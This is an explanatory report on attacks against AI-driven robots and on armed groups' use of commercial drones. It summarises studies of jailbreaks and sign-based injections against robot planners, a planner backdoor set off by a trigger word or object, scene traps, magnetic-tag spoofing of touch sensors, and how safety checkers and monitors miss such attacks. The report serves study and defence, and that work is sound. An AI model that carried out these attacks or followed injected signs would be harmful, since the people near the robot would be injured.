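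RoboGuard was much less effective in independent tests than in its developers' tests, where it cut unsafe plans by 97%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a household simulator and 300 harmful tasks, such as starting a fire, disguised with five published attack methods. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard halved the rate of harm, from 47.7% of cases without a safeguard to 23.9%.

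In the same simulator, RoboGuard failed to flag 82% of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes steered the robot away from harm by making it plan again, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of an unflagged request as one where the safeguard never intervened. The 23.9% figure is more useful because it measures what happened in the simulated home.

Although RoboGuard makes only one model call, it also made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long with GPT-4o as the planner and 15 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable before a robot fetches a box, but not when a car has to brake.

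RoboSafe, a stricter safeguard in the comparison, reduced harm to 5.8% of cases with GPT-4o but also blocked 91% of safe requests.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on a 2026 robot model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, using six sets of images, with each image paired with a harmful request and a safe one. On the set designed to cover every type of harm, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the Pennsylvania group's automated attack from 81% to 31%. Another attack, which describes the harmful act in innocent terms, succeeded 94% of the time with or without RoboGuard. RoboGuard made no difference to this second attack on the other five sets either.

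The robot model accepted every safe request with RoboGuard. A written safety instruction from Google performed about as well overall and needs neither a map nor formal logic. But the model only had to accept or refuse each request, so the test may have made little use of RoboGuard's main strength, which is checking a detailed plan.

### Missing rules and false maps

RoboGuard can enforce only the rules it has. In the office example, none of these rules would stop the robot from leaving the box at the top of a staircase. RoboGuard's developers could add a rule about stairs, but a home contains many hazards, and some come from combinations of harmless objects. Dangers that the rules didn't cover may partly explain the gap between the developers' results and those from the household simulator.

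An attacker who knows the rules can look for such gaps. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested an automated attacker that could see RoboGuard's rules and its verdict on each action. The attacker's success rate rose from 5.7% to 10%. The paper's authors had an interest in finding RoboGuard's weaknesses because they were presenting a competing system, which no attack defeated in these tests. Still, RoboGuard's developers found a change in the same direction.

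A plan can also leave out the detail that makes it dangerous. Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" and "violently" sometimes disappeared when the system turned a request into robot commands. If a plan to pour boiling water over a person's hand and a plan to pour water over a plant both contain only "pour" and "water", a checker has less evidence to tell them apart.

The check also depends on an accurate map. If the map doesn't mark the north door as an emergency exit, the trusted model lacks the information it needs to write the rule about that door, and plan B passes even though the software correctly applies the rules it was given.

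A false sign could cause this error if the mapping software reads signs to identify rooms and doors. The same sign might then mislead the planner and remove the rule that should have stopped the planner. RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from its trusted model, but not words that enter through the map. The tests by its developers, by Wang and colleagues and by Yeke and colleagues all used harmful requests, so they don't show how often this would happen.

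### A checker with the planner's weaknesses

RoboGuard's developers used GPT-4o both as the planner and as the trusted model. This is convenient, but a checker helps most when its mistakes differ from the planner's. Suppose a sign misleads the planner in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of bad plans. The attack succeeds in 1% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in all 10% if the checker misses exactly the plans that came from misleading signs.

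RoboGuard gives its two copies of GPT-4o different jobs and information, which should make their mistakes less alike. But both copies have the same general knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't include the fact that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, the planner may have the robot mix them and the trusted model may not write a rule against it.

When Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model to check its own plans, they found signs that the checker and the planner made the same mistakes. On GPT-4o and Gemini, most of the failures that remained after checking involved notes that claimed authority, the type that had misled the planner most often. The checker received the original photograph, so it could also read the note.

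A safety checker can miss more harmful requests when it is given a camera image, even one that contains no sign. Wang and colleagues tested the safety model Llama Guard 3 Vision on the planner's proposed actions. It missed 44% of harmful requests when given only text and 66% when also given an image of the room. The researchers suggest that the ordinary contents of a home made the requests seem harmless. But a checker needs an image to detect hazards such as a candle next to a curtain.

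Some robots also use a model to judge whether they have completed a task. A note in the robot's view could in principle deceive that model. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a review published in November 2026, found no study that had tested this.

### The user's authority and the sign's

A sign can redirect a robot without making it do anything dangerous. If a note sends a parcel to the wrong office or a piece of fruit to the wrong basket, the plan may not break any safety rule, in which case RoboGuard would not reject it. Preventing this requires checking whether the source of an instruction has authority over the robot, as DJI's server should have done before letting one customer command another's vacuum.

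*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes such a check, which compares the robot's plan with what the user authorised. In one experiment, a language model wrote 60 injected instructions, refining them after seeing how the planner responded. The planner, a small Qwen model, produced 36 plans that went beyond its orders. For example, it extended the robot's working area in eight of ten attempts. The check blocked all 36 plans, as well as 50 from an earlier experiment. Blocking all 86 is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

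This check works best when the user has stated the task precisely. "Take this box to reception" clearly rules out the north door, but "Tidy the office" leaves the robot to decide where things go, and it may need to read shelf labels to do so. The check then has to distinguish labels that help with the task from notes that change it.

Ignoring all writing would also be unsafe. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot-arm demonstration in which a user asked for a toy to be put in a box, and GPT-4o planned to pick it up despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another demonstration, GPT-4o refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words on a nearby artwork. The researchers' filter handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are little evidence of how reliable it would be on a busy street.

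A robot could accept written instructions only from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household, where the robot knows who may give it orders. But on a public road, a self-driving car has to respond to a sign held by a construction worker it has never encountered, and the sign carries no digital signature. Their university reports that the group plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions and check whether they fit the robot's mission.

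Robots could also treat warnings and permissions differently. A sign could make a robot more careful, but could not change the task its user had set or permit something the robot would otherwise consider unsafe. A delivery robot would stop at a notice that the sidewalk was closed, but a drone would still avoid a crowded roof even if a sign marked it as safe. An attacker could still use false warnings to delay a robot, as the man in Denver did with traffic cones. For a delivery robot this usually means a late delivery, but a drone with a failing battery has to land somewhere, and false warnings on every safe roof could leave it with no good place to land.

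## Robot models tampered with in training or misled by altered objects

An attacker can redirect a robot's planner with printed signs, without altering its model, or can tamper with the model before the robot goes into service. To demonstrate such tampering, researchers at Binghamton University in New York State secretly trained a robot's planner to react to a particular word. When a request to serve an apple contained that word, the robot struck an artificial hand with a toy knife.

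*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported the experiment in October. The first five steps of the robot's plan suited the request: finding the apple, picking it up, putting it on the cutting board, finding the knife and grasping it. Only the sixth step, cutting the hand, revealed the attack.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Somebody has to write it into the code of an ordinary program, where a reviewer might find it, but a trained model can pick it up from its training examples. Most examples pair a normal request with a normal plan, while a small share pair a request containing the trigger with the attacker's plan. The model learns to reproduce both. What it learns is spread across a large set of numbers, where nobody can read the exception as a rule.

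*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) explains that many robots use a general language model on a company's server, with a small add-on that adapts it to the robot's job. The researchers tampered only with the add-on, so anyone inspecting the general model would have found nothing wrong.

Before the robot goes into service, the attacker must supply training examples for the add-on or help train it, as a dishonest contractor might. Later, a request to the robot must contain the trigger word. The attacker does not need to touch the robot's hardware or change the model on the server.

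A trigger can also be something the robot sees. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a backdoor on a small robot arm in which an everyday object in the camera's view made the arm reverse its instruction, so a request to put rubbish in the bin became one to put the bin in the rubbish. An attacker can leave such an object in the room and doesn't have to speak to the robot.

Some backdoors are easy to set off by accident. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave one planner ten triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words in the same position produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% using the researchers' own method. Routine testing would probably expose a planner with the older triggers.

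### Planning success and execution success

The researchers tested tampered planners built on seven language models. The planners generated 97.3% to 100% of the steps the attacker wanted when the trigger was present, and almost never generated a harmful step without it.

This score gives equal credit for finding the knife, grasping it and cutting the hand, although a plan to slice an apple would also include the first two steps. A plan that left out the cut would still score two-thirds. But the effect on the results is small, because even if every missing step in the lowest-scoring test was the cut, about 92% of the plans included it.

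The researchers also ran plans in a household simulator, but they measured success rates there only for ordinary requests without the trigger. Untampered planners completed 37% to 69% of these tasks on average, depending on the language model, and tampered planners completed 45% to 71%, so the robot's everyday performance would have given an owner no reason to suspect tampering. But planners that fail at so many ordinary tasks would presumably fail at some harmful ones too.

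The physical robot was an arm on a wheeled base, with a camera overhead and toy fruit on a table. A single demonstration showed that a real machine can carry out the harmful plan, but one demonstration can't give a success rate, and the near-100% figures are for written plans.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey, recommend reporting two rates, both as shares of all N trials:

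planning success = (trials with a plan that meets the attacker's aim) / N

execution success = (trials with a physical outcome that meets the attacker's aim) / N

Suppose that 100 trials yield 80 harmful plans and 30 harmful acts. Planning success is then 80% and execution success is 30%. The other 50 plans might fail because the robot can't reach the object, lacks the skill or stops to avoid a collision.

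A paper might also divide 30 by 80 and report 37.5% as the attack's physical success rate. That figure leaves out the 20 trials in which the planner resisted the attack, so it is not comparable with another paper's 30% of all trials. It can also misstate how often a harmful plan leads to a harmful act. If 10 of the 30 harmful acts followed plans that looked harmless, only 20 of the 80 harmful plans, or 25%, led to harmful acts.

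### A second model to check the plan

The Binghamton group also built PROTEA, a checker that uses a separate language model to judge whether a plan is harmful. Unlike RoboGuard, which tests plans against formal rules, PROTEA does not need a written rule for every danger. The Binghamton attack tampered only with the add-on, so a judge model running without it should not have the backdoor.

Some plans are hard to judge because no single step looks dangerous. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. The paper's checker first cuts its description of the room down to the objects involved in the plan. It then judges one step at a time, updating a record of where things are and what has happened to them. For comparison, the researchers had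 the models judge each whole plan in a single pass, with the full description of the room.

To test both methods, they took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and made harmful versions by inserting 91 handwritten behaviours, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hardest. The results for three of the six models show the effect of checking step by step. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the checker caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

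| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these models, step-by-step checking caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. When they checked each step alone, they flagged a robot for walking towards a rubbish bin, switching a light back on or throwing away clean towels. The other three models did worse in a single pass, catching between 51% and 79% of the harmful plans. Altaweel and colleagues report that step-by-step checking substantially improved their recall, so the best method depends on which model does the checking. All six models are now old, and a current one might benefit less from step-by-step checking of a long plan.

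False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in this test, because almost all the plans in a home are harmless. Suppose, as another invented example, that one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and that a checker catches 95% of harmful plans but wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would stop about 500 harmless ones and probably the one harmful one, which would lead many owners to turn it off.

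The researchers did not measure delay, but the step-by-step method needs two model calls for each safe step, one to judge it and one to update the record. A ten-step plan therefore takes about 20 calls, compared with one for the single-pass method. The researchers also had a physical robot follow a harmful plan, and it threw a container of medicine into a bin. The demonstration showed that a robot could carry out a plan from the test set, but it did not show that the checker would have stopped the robot in time.

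### When there is no plan to read

PROTEA and RoboGuard both need a list of steps, but a vision-language-action model may produce only numbers for the next movements of the arm and gripper, so a checker would have no line such as "cut hand" to find. Some models also provide written reasoning, but checking that instead is not safe, because the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues includes an attack that uses a printed pattern to corrupt it.

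Researchers have misdirected robot models with patterned patches, altered textures on solid objects, and light or sound aimed at the sensors. The computed patterns work like the stickers that stop cars from recognising road signs, but they shift the robot's movements directly. The error can grow as the control loop repeats. A hand that drifts one millimetre at each step is five centimetres off after 50 steps, although no single step looks suspicious.

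An object can also mislead a robot without any special pattern. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) only rearranged objects already in the scene, without changing the model, the instruction or the camera. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can safely pick up an object that stands on its own, but if someone has balanced a heavy object on top, the same movement makes the heavy object fall.

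The researchers prepared 143 scenarios, each with three versions: a safe layout, a trap, and a control with the same objects in an unusual but harmless arrangement. The control tests whether a robot fails because of the danger or only because the scene looks odd. A trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing, and five volunteers had to agree that the layout looked plausible.

Researchers tested five models that control robots, four of them vision-language-action models. In the safe layouts, the models completed between 80% and 96% of tasks. In the trap layouts, the models caused the hazard 83.4% of the time on average, usually by making almost the same movements as in the safe layouts. People shown a sample of the scenes recognised the dangers accurately, so the robots' cameras were capturing the essential information.

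The researchers kept only scenes in which the normal action would cause harm, so the 83.4% does not estimate the chance of an accident in an untidy house. A robot that ignored its surroundings would have scored close to 100%. A child or a tired colleague could create the same hazard by leaving the same objects in the same places. If an attacker places them, the accident can happen hours after the attacker has left, and the room holds no evidence of tampering.

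Liu, Lei and colleagues found a similar weakness on physical robots. Their safeguard lowered the hazard rate on those robots by 62.9 percentage points, so the rate without it was at least 62.9%.

### False readings from a robot's fingertips

A robot hand that handles eggs or glassware needs to know how hard it is pressing, which a camera can't easily show. Some hands use magnetic touch sensors. Each has a small magnet in a soft layer above a group of magnetic field detectors. Pressing the layer moves the magnet, and software converts the change in the field into a force. The strength of the field falls with the cube of distance,

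B ∝ 1 / r³

so halving the distance makes the field eight times as strong, and the sensor can register a very light touch.

Other magnetic fields could cause false readings, so manufacturers subtract one detector's reading from its neighbour's. This removes the field from a loudspeaker some distance away, for example, because that field is nearly the same at each detector. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *PhantomTac* that this protection fails when another magnet is very close, because its field then differs sharply between detectors, just as the sensor's own does. They hid a thin magnetic tag under a label on an object, and the sensor reported a false force when the robot gripped the object.

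The robot's control software then adjusted its grip in response to the error. Depending on the direction of the false force, the hand either crushed the object or held it too loosely and dropped it. In tests on real robots, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time as long as the hand gripped within 8 millimetres of the expected place. A warehouse robot that picks up identical boxes in the same way all day is much more likely to meet this condition than a home robot, which might grip a bottle anywhere.

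The attacker has to study the sensor model beforehand but needs no access to the robot. The underlying weakness appeared in commercial sensors from more than one manufacturer.

*GhostTac* (2026) describes using electromagnetic interference to disturb touch sensors from a distance, and reports 100% success in controlling the size of the false force. That attack needs a working transmitter near the robot at the right moment. A tag needs no power and stays in place after the attacker leaves, but it affects only the object it is attached to.

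Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with other signals, such as those from the hand's motors. If the fingertip sensor registers almost no force while the motors are exerting high force, one of the two signals is wrong. A fixed limit on motor force should also reduce the damage, because it doesn't depend on the touch reading. However, the limit wouldn't prevent a grip that is too loose, and one high enough for lifting a toolbox would still let the hand crush an egg.

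### What researchers have studied most

Liu, Guo and colleagues catalogued 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies published up to 15 August 2026. They sorted the studies by the part of the system involved, and counted a study more than once if it involved several parts.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and robot skills | 29 | 46 |
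| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Models, training data and their suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| User's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Motors and emergency stopping | 5 | 18 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Half the attack records involve sensors and half involve actions, with some overlap. Defence work concentrates on the last stages before the robot moves. This makes sense if designers can't be sure a model is trustworthy, but a check on the movement may miss a false entry in the robot's memory that makes each later movement look reasonable.

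The counts reflect researchers' interest rather than how dangerous the attacks are. Vision-language-action models are a popular subject, and researchers can test attacks on their images and movements in a simulator and get a clear score. Only 6 attack records and 2 defence records cover networks and outside services, even though the hijackers of the Ecovacs vacuums sent their commands through the manufacturer's servers.

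The survey's scope explains part of the difference. It focuses on robots that use foundation models and includes only a few studies of ordinary robot software, so it leaves out most conventional flaws, such as those in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up. A low count could mean that an attack is rare, that it is hard to test, or that specialists in another field publish the research on it.

### Checking actions as the robot works

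The safeguard in *EnvTrap* is a vision-language model that predicts what will happen if the robot carries out its next action. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot plans again. In simulation, this lowered the hazard rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points, to roughly 7%. The safeguard also helped in scenarios left out of its training, but these came from the same collection of traps, so they are weaker evidence that it would help against new kinds of danger.

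With the safeguard, the success rate in safe layouts stayed above 77% in simulation, slightly below the 80% that the weakest model achieved without it. The safeguard therefore appears to reduce useful work only modestly, but false stops could be more common in most kitchens, which have more harmless clutter than the test layouts.

The safeguard runs alongside the robot's own model to save time. This works for movements that the robot can undo, but Liu, Lei and colleagues recognise that the check must finish before any action that would itself cause the harm, such as pulling out the object at the bottom of a stack. The robot must therefore know which actions are irreversible. In a trap, knowing this depends on the relationship that the robot tends to overlook.

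Delay matters more for fast movements. If a robot updates its movements 50 times a second, a one-second check lasts 50 updates, and an arm travelling at half a metre per second moves 50 centimetres in that time. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using simple software to enforce limits on position, speed and force at every update, and a large model to examine the meaning of the action less often, or when something seems unusual.

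Attackers can also exploit a robot's safety responses. The survey includes one study that repeatedly triggered these responses to keep a robot from working, and another that used altered images to freeze a vision-language-action model. A stopped robot is usually only a nuisance, but it can be dangerous if it is holding a patient or blocking a fire exit. A safeguard therefore needs to be able to finish or back out of a task safely, as well as halt it.

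### Hardening the model and controlling where it comes from

Developers can also train a model to resist altered images, or to depend less on the parts of an image that attackers are likely to exploit. This training adds little or no delay when the robot is working. VLAGuard, one such method in the survey, was tested in 2,000 real-world trials. But the training prepares a model for the kinds of attack its developers thought of, and a robot maker that rents a closed model over the internet may have no way to retrain it.

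Retraining also does not reliably remove a backdoor. The survey describes INFUSE, an attack designed to keep the backdoor in place after a customer trains the model further on clean data. Good performance after retraining is little evidence that the backdoor is gone, since the tampered Binghamton planners handled ordinary tasks about as well as untampered ones.

A maker can guard against backdoors before they reach the robot by recording who supplied each set of training examples, restricting who may train the add-on, and signing the finished files so that the robot rejects altered ones. These measures cause no false stops, and checking a signature when the robot starts takes little time.

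Signing would not have stopped the Binghamton attack, because the tampering happened before there was a finished file to sign. A maker who trusted the contractor would have signed the tampered add-on, and the robot would have accepted it. Checking the training examples is harder, because a few harmful ones may be hidden among thousands. The maker could have a second team train an add-on from separately collected examples and compare the two. However, the add-ons might differ only when the trigger is present, and the testers would not know what the trigger was.

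Source controls also don't stop attacks that use a stack of objects or a magnetic tag, because these attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with. To defend against them, a robot needs checks on its movements and a second way to measure what its hand is doing.

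## Shop-bought drones used as weapons

Since 2024, armed groups in Colombia have carried out hundreds of bomb attacks with small drones, most of them commercial models. The groups owned the drones, so they didn't have to deceive a sensor, break into a server or tamper with a model. These repurposed drones have killed dozens of people, while nobody is known to have died in a malicious takeover of a connected car or a home robot.

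### How many attacks there have been

In 2016, Colombia's government signed a peace agreement with FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group. FARC factions that rejected the agreement and another guerrilla group, the National Liberation Army (ELN), are still fighting and compete for profits from drug trafficking and illegal mining. According to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper from the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), people near the border with Ecuador reported in 2018 that armed groups were using drones to watch over coca crops. A year later the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives in the same area.

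The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of drone attacks in the country. ACLED, an independent organisation that monitors political violence, recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025.

*Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*, from Latin America Reports, explains that the ministry counts only attacks that hit a target or caused damage. The ministry's total is probably higher despite this narrower definition because soldiers report attacks on remote posts that outside monitors never hear about. UNMAS also gives a figure for 2024 of 119 officially reported incidents, about twice the ministry's 61. The UNMAS figure presumably includes failed attacks.

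*Colombia Drone Warfare*, an assessment by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, gives a much larger number, citing ministry data on 8,395 attempted attacks between 2024 and 2026. It also cites 418 verified strikes reported by intelligence sources. The 5% success rate implied by these figures is uncertain because they come from different sources and an "attempt" might include any suspicious drone near a base.

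| Period | ACLED | Defence ministry | Other counts | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 | 119 reported incidents | No yearly total | No yearly total |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 | – | 20 | 297 |
| January–May 2026 | – | – | 121 (UN) | 21 | 145 |
| January–September 2026 | – | – | 323 (Ideas for Peace Foundation) | No total | No total |
| January–November 2026 | – | – | 358 (press report) | No total | No total |

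The figure of 323 comes from a Colombian think tank and is 95% higher than the think tank's count for the same months of 2025. It appears in *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks*, an Associated Press story carried by the American broadcaster ABC News (2026). The story describes the 323 as attacks nationwide, but *318 ataques con drones contra la Fuerza Pública en 2026* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) reports that the same think tank counted 318 attacks on the security forces alone by early October. The 323 therefore probably leaves out most attacks on civilians and rival groups.

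The highest total for 2026 is 358, from Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026). B.T.'s *Guerillagrupper og regering skruer op for angreb i Colombia* (2026) reports that a military document seen by the news agency AFP showed an average of more than one attack a day, which is consistent with that total. Comparing the 358 with the ministry's 333 for 2025 would suggest slow growth, but the two counts may not use the same definition. The think tank's comparison is better evidence because it uses the think tank's own figures for both years.

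Attacks have increased faster since President Abelardo de la Espriella took office on 7 August 2026 and stepped up air strikes on the groups. Periódico Zócalo reports 140% more attacks between that date and 11 November than in the same period of 2025. De la Espriella calls the attacks retaliation for the crackdown. Retaliation may explain some of the increase, but a UN bulletin (2026) shows that attacks were already rising every month, from 13 in January to 32 in May.

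### Deaths and injuries

Al Jazeera's *Hear them before I see them* reports that the defence ministry counted 20 dead and 297 injured in 2025. The UN counted 21 dead and 145 wounded in the first five months of 2026. The UN recorded about one death for every six attacks, compared with one for every 17 in the ministry's 2025 figures. The attacks may have become deadlier, or the difference may arise because the UN relies on open sources such as news reports, which are more likely to cover fatal attacks.

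Other official statements give different totals. The Latin American Post reports that Gustavo Petro, the previous president, said drones had killed 58 soldiers and police officers since April 2024. Grey Dynamics cites Colombian authorities who had documented 17 deaths from April 2024 to October 2025. Petro may have included people who died in larger assaults that also involved other weapons.

A single disputed event can change the total considerably. In August 2025 a police helicopter came down during an anti-drug operation, and 13 officers died. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, describes this as a drone attack that killed at least 12. UNMAS is uncertain whether a drone or mines at the landing site caused the deaths. Thirteen deaths would be about two-thirds of the ministry's total for the year.

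UNMAS wrongly attributes a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025 to drones. The ministry recorded no successful drone attacks in 2023, so the 464 must include casualties from other causes.

No complete toll for 2026 has appeared. Counter-IED Report's *Colombia* (2026) says an attack in September on a garrison in Colombia's Catatumbo region, near Venezuela, killed three soldiers, one more than first reported. Four more died in November when drones attacked a patrol in Tibú, in the same region. On 1 December, Semana's *Más de 120 ataques con drones con explosivos ha recibido el Ejército* (2026) reported that three soldiers had died in southern Bolívar and that drones had attacked the army more than 120 times in three months.

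### Who was hit

Soldiers and police are the main targets. Of the 121 attacks in the UN's count, 46 were aimed at the army and 26 at the police. Another 14 hit homes, six hit rival armed groups and three hit schools. Civilians made up 32% of the people killed or wounded, or about 53 of 166. The UN's total appears to include at least one attack that never took place, because its list of incidents includes a drone that the authorities found and disabled near Bogotá's main airport in May.

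Colombia has no official statistics on civilians killed or injured by drones, so their share in earlier years is unknown. In individual cases, many of the victims were children. A drone killed a 10-year-old boy on a football pitch in 2024. In May 2025, an explosive fell on a home in Tibú during fighting between armed groups, killing a 12-year-old boy and his mother. That October, an attack in Cauca, in the south-west, injured eight students aged 11 to 13.

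Attacks have also moved closer to cities. In November 2026, drones attacked police headquarters in Cúcuta, a regional capital. *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack* (Alsema, 2026) reports that the attack injured three civilians and damaged more than 60 homes, but did only minor damage inside the police compound. The police were jamming the drones, which reportedly made them hit the neighbourhood instead.

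### Why armed groups adopted drones

Price is the most obvious reason groups use shop-bought drones as weapons. Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026) describes groups with large incomes from cocaine using store-bought drones that are available online. According to UNMAS, drones also let a group attack with fewer fighters on the ground and less risk to the operator. Between attacks, groups can use the same drones to follow army patrols and intimidate villages.

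Drones have also weakened the state's control of the air, one of its main advantages over guerrilla groups. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Colombian government's helicopters and gunships faced no threat in the air during Plan Colombia, a long American aid programme. Guerrilla groups that can't afford an air force can now use drones to attack bases from above.

UNMAS argues that the groups want to control the routes used for drug trafficking and illegal mining rather than defeat the army. Controlling the routes only requires making them dangerous for soldiers and police. This would explain why so many attacks hit police stations and patrols, and why the groups find drones useful even though most attacks kill nobody.

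By 2025 nearly all the major armed groups were thought to have armed drones, and ACLED's count of affected municipalities had risen from 12 to 41 in a year. B.T. reports that the authorities blame the ELN for most of the attacks in 2026 and a FARC faction led by Iván Mordisco for the next largest share.

Armed groups may soon rely less on shop-bought drones. In late November 2026, police in the southern city of Pasto said they had found a workshop where members of the largest FARC faction were making drones. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that the groups had turned to manufacturing as legal imports became harder. If he is right, import restrictions have had some effect, but probably less than the government hoped.

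### Why repurposing needs no security flaw

Better passwords and repaired software don't prevent an armed group from using its own drones as weapons, because the group, as the owner, would pass the ownership check that DJI's vacuum server lacked. They may even help the attacker slightly, because a drone with a well-protected radio link is harder for the police to take over in flight.

Regulating repurposing is also harder than fixing a security flaw. A manufacturer can fix a flaw without harming honest owners, but restricting sales or flights affects farmers, surveyors and film crews as well as armed groups. UNMAS reports that Colombia had 7,291 registered drones in 2025, up from 55 in 2022.

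### Islamic State, Caracas and Mexico

Islamic State was the first armed group to use commercial drones as weapons on a large scale. In October 2016 one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq and wounded two French soldiers. By early 2017 it was regularly attacking Iraqi troops from the air in the battle for Mosul. Raymond Thomas, the American general then in charge of special operations, recalled a 24-hour period with 70 drones in the air, though some were probably used only for surveillance.

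At the time, the group held cities and had workshops, experienced bomb-makers and buyers who ordered equipment through companies abroad. Its drone attacks declined as it lost that territory, although it could presumably still have bought drones. Colombia's armed groups have similar resources. UNMAS reports that FARC factions recruited former explosives experts after the 2016 agreement.

On 4 August 2018, attackers tried to assassinate Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two drones that exploded near an outdoor military ceremony in Caracas where he was speaking. Maduro was unhurt, and the government said seven soldiers were injured. Video footage supports the government's account that drones were involved, although some early reports blamed a gas explosion in a nearby flat. It is less clear who organised the attack, because the government used it to accuse a wide range of opponents.

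Mexican criminal groups have used drones as weapons for longer, against rival gangs, soldiers and villages. Mexico's defence ministry counted 107 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. Mexico's total for 2022 was almost four times Colombia's official total for 2024. However, the Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reports, citing ACLED data, that Colombia now has more drone attacks than any other country in the Americas.

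### Foiled plots and unconfirmed sightings

In November 2024, US prosecutors charged a Tennessee man with planning to attack an electricity substation in Nashville with a drone carrying explosives. The FBI arrested him before the drone took off. Undercover agents had been involved for months and had supplied the supposed explosives, which were inert. The case is evidence that someone wanted to carry out such an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether he could have done so alone, because the most dangerous part of the plan depended on people working for the FBI.

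Investigators never found a drone behind many other alarming reports. In December 2018, drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights, but police never identified an operator or published proof that a drone had been there. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones over New Jersey and nearby states, but only about 100 produced leads worth following. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars.

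These sightings cost airports and passengers a great deal, but they shouldn't be counted as attacks. Including them would make the threat in Britain and the United States look comparable to that in Colombia, where investigators have found wreckage, damaged buildings and casualties.

### What autonomy adds

A person flew most of the drones in these attacks, watching through the camera or following the drone by eye. But an ordinary camera drone keeps itself level, corrects for wind and holds its position when the pilot lets go of the controls. This basic autonomy has probably helped armed groups more than any other kind, because it lets a beginner fly a machine that would otherwise take long practice to control.

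Drones with more advanced autonomy can make some decisions as well as keep themselves balanced. A drone can follow a stored route using satellite navigation, which false signals can disrupt. It can also use its camera to keep heading for a target that a person has selected. The most advanced systems would search for and choose a target without human approval.

The war in Ukraine provides most of the public evidence on the first two abilities. A remote pilot needs a radio link, and both armies jam these links heavily, so manufacturers have added onboard guidance that can keep a drone on course when the link fails. Soldiers and manufacturers on both sides report that this reduces their dependence on radio, but the figures on how much it raises the success rate come mostly from people who make or use the systems.

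On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, with 117 small drones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. According to Ukraine, each drone had a remote human pilot, and software could continue the mission if the pilot lost the connection.

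The strikes show that small, cheap drones can destroy aircraft worth many millions of dollars each. Autonomy's contribution is unclear because Ukraine hasn't published how many drones finished their flights without a pilot. The operation also took about a year and a half to prepare and used the resources of a national intelligence service.

### Whether armed groups use autonomous drones

Some non-state groups have used the simpler kind of autonomy, in which a drone flies a set route without a pilot. Russia's defence ministry said that 13 home-made drones sent against its bases in Syria in January 2018 were following stored satellite coordinates. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have long used attack drones that work this way. The Houthi drones are military designs developed with Iranian help, so they are weak evidence of what a group can do with shop-bought drones.

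There appears to be no confirmed public case of a non-state group using a commercial drone that found or tracked its own target. UNMAS describes the armed drones in Colombia as "mainly remote operated" and treats autonomy as a future concern. The only attack drone with an autonomous mode that the UNMAS paper mentions belongs to the Colombian state, which presented it in July 2025.

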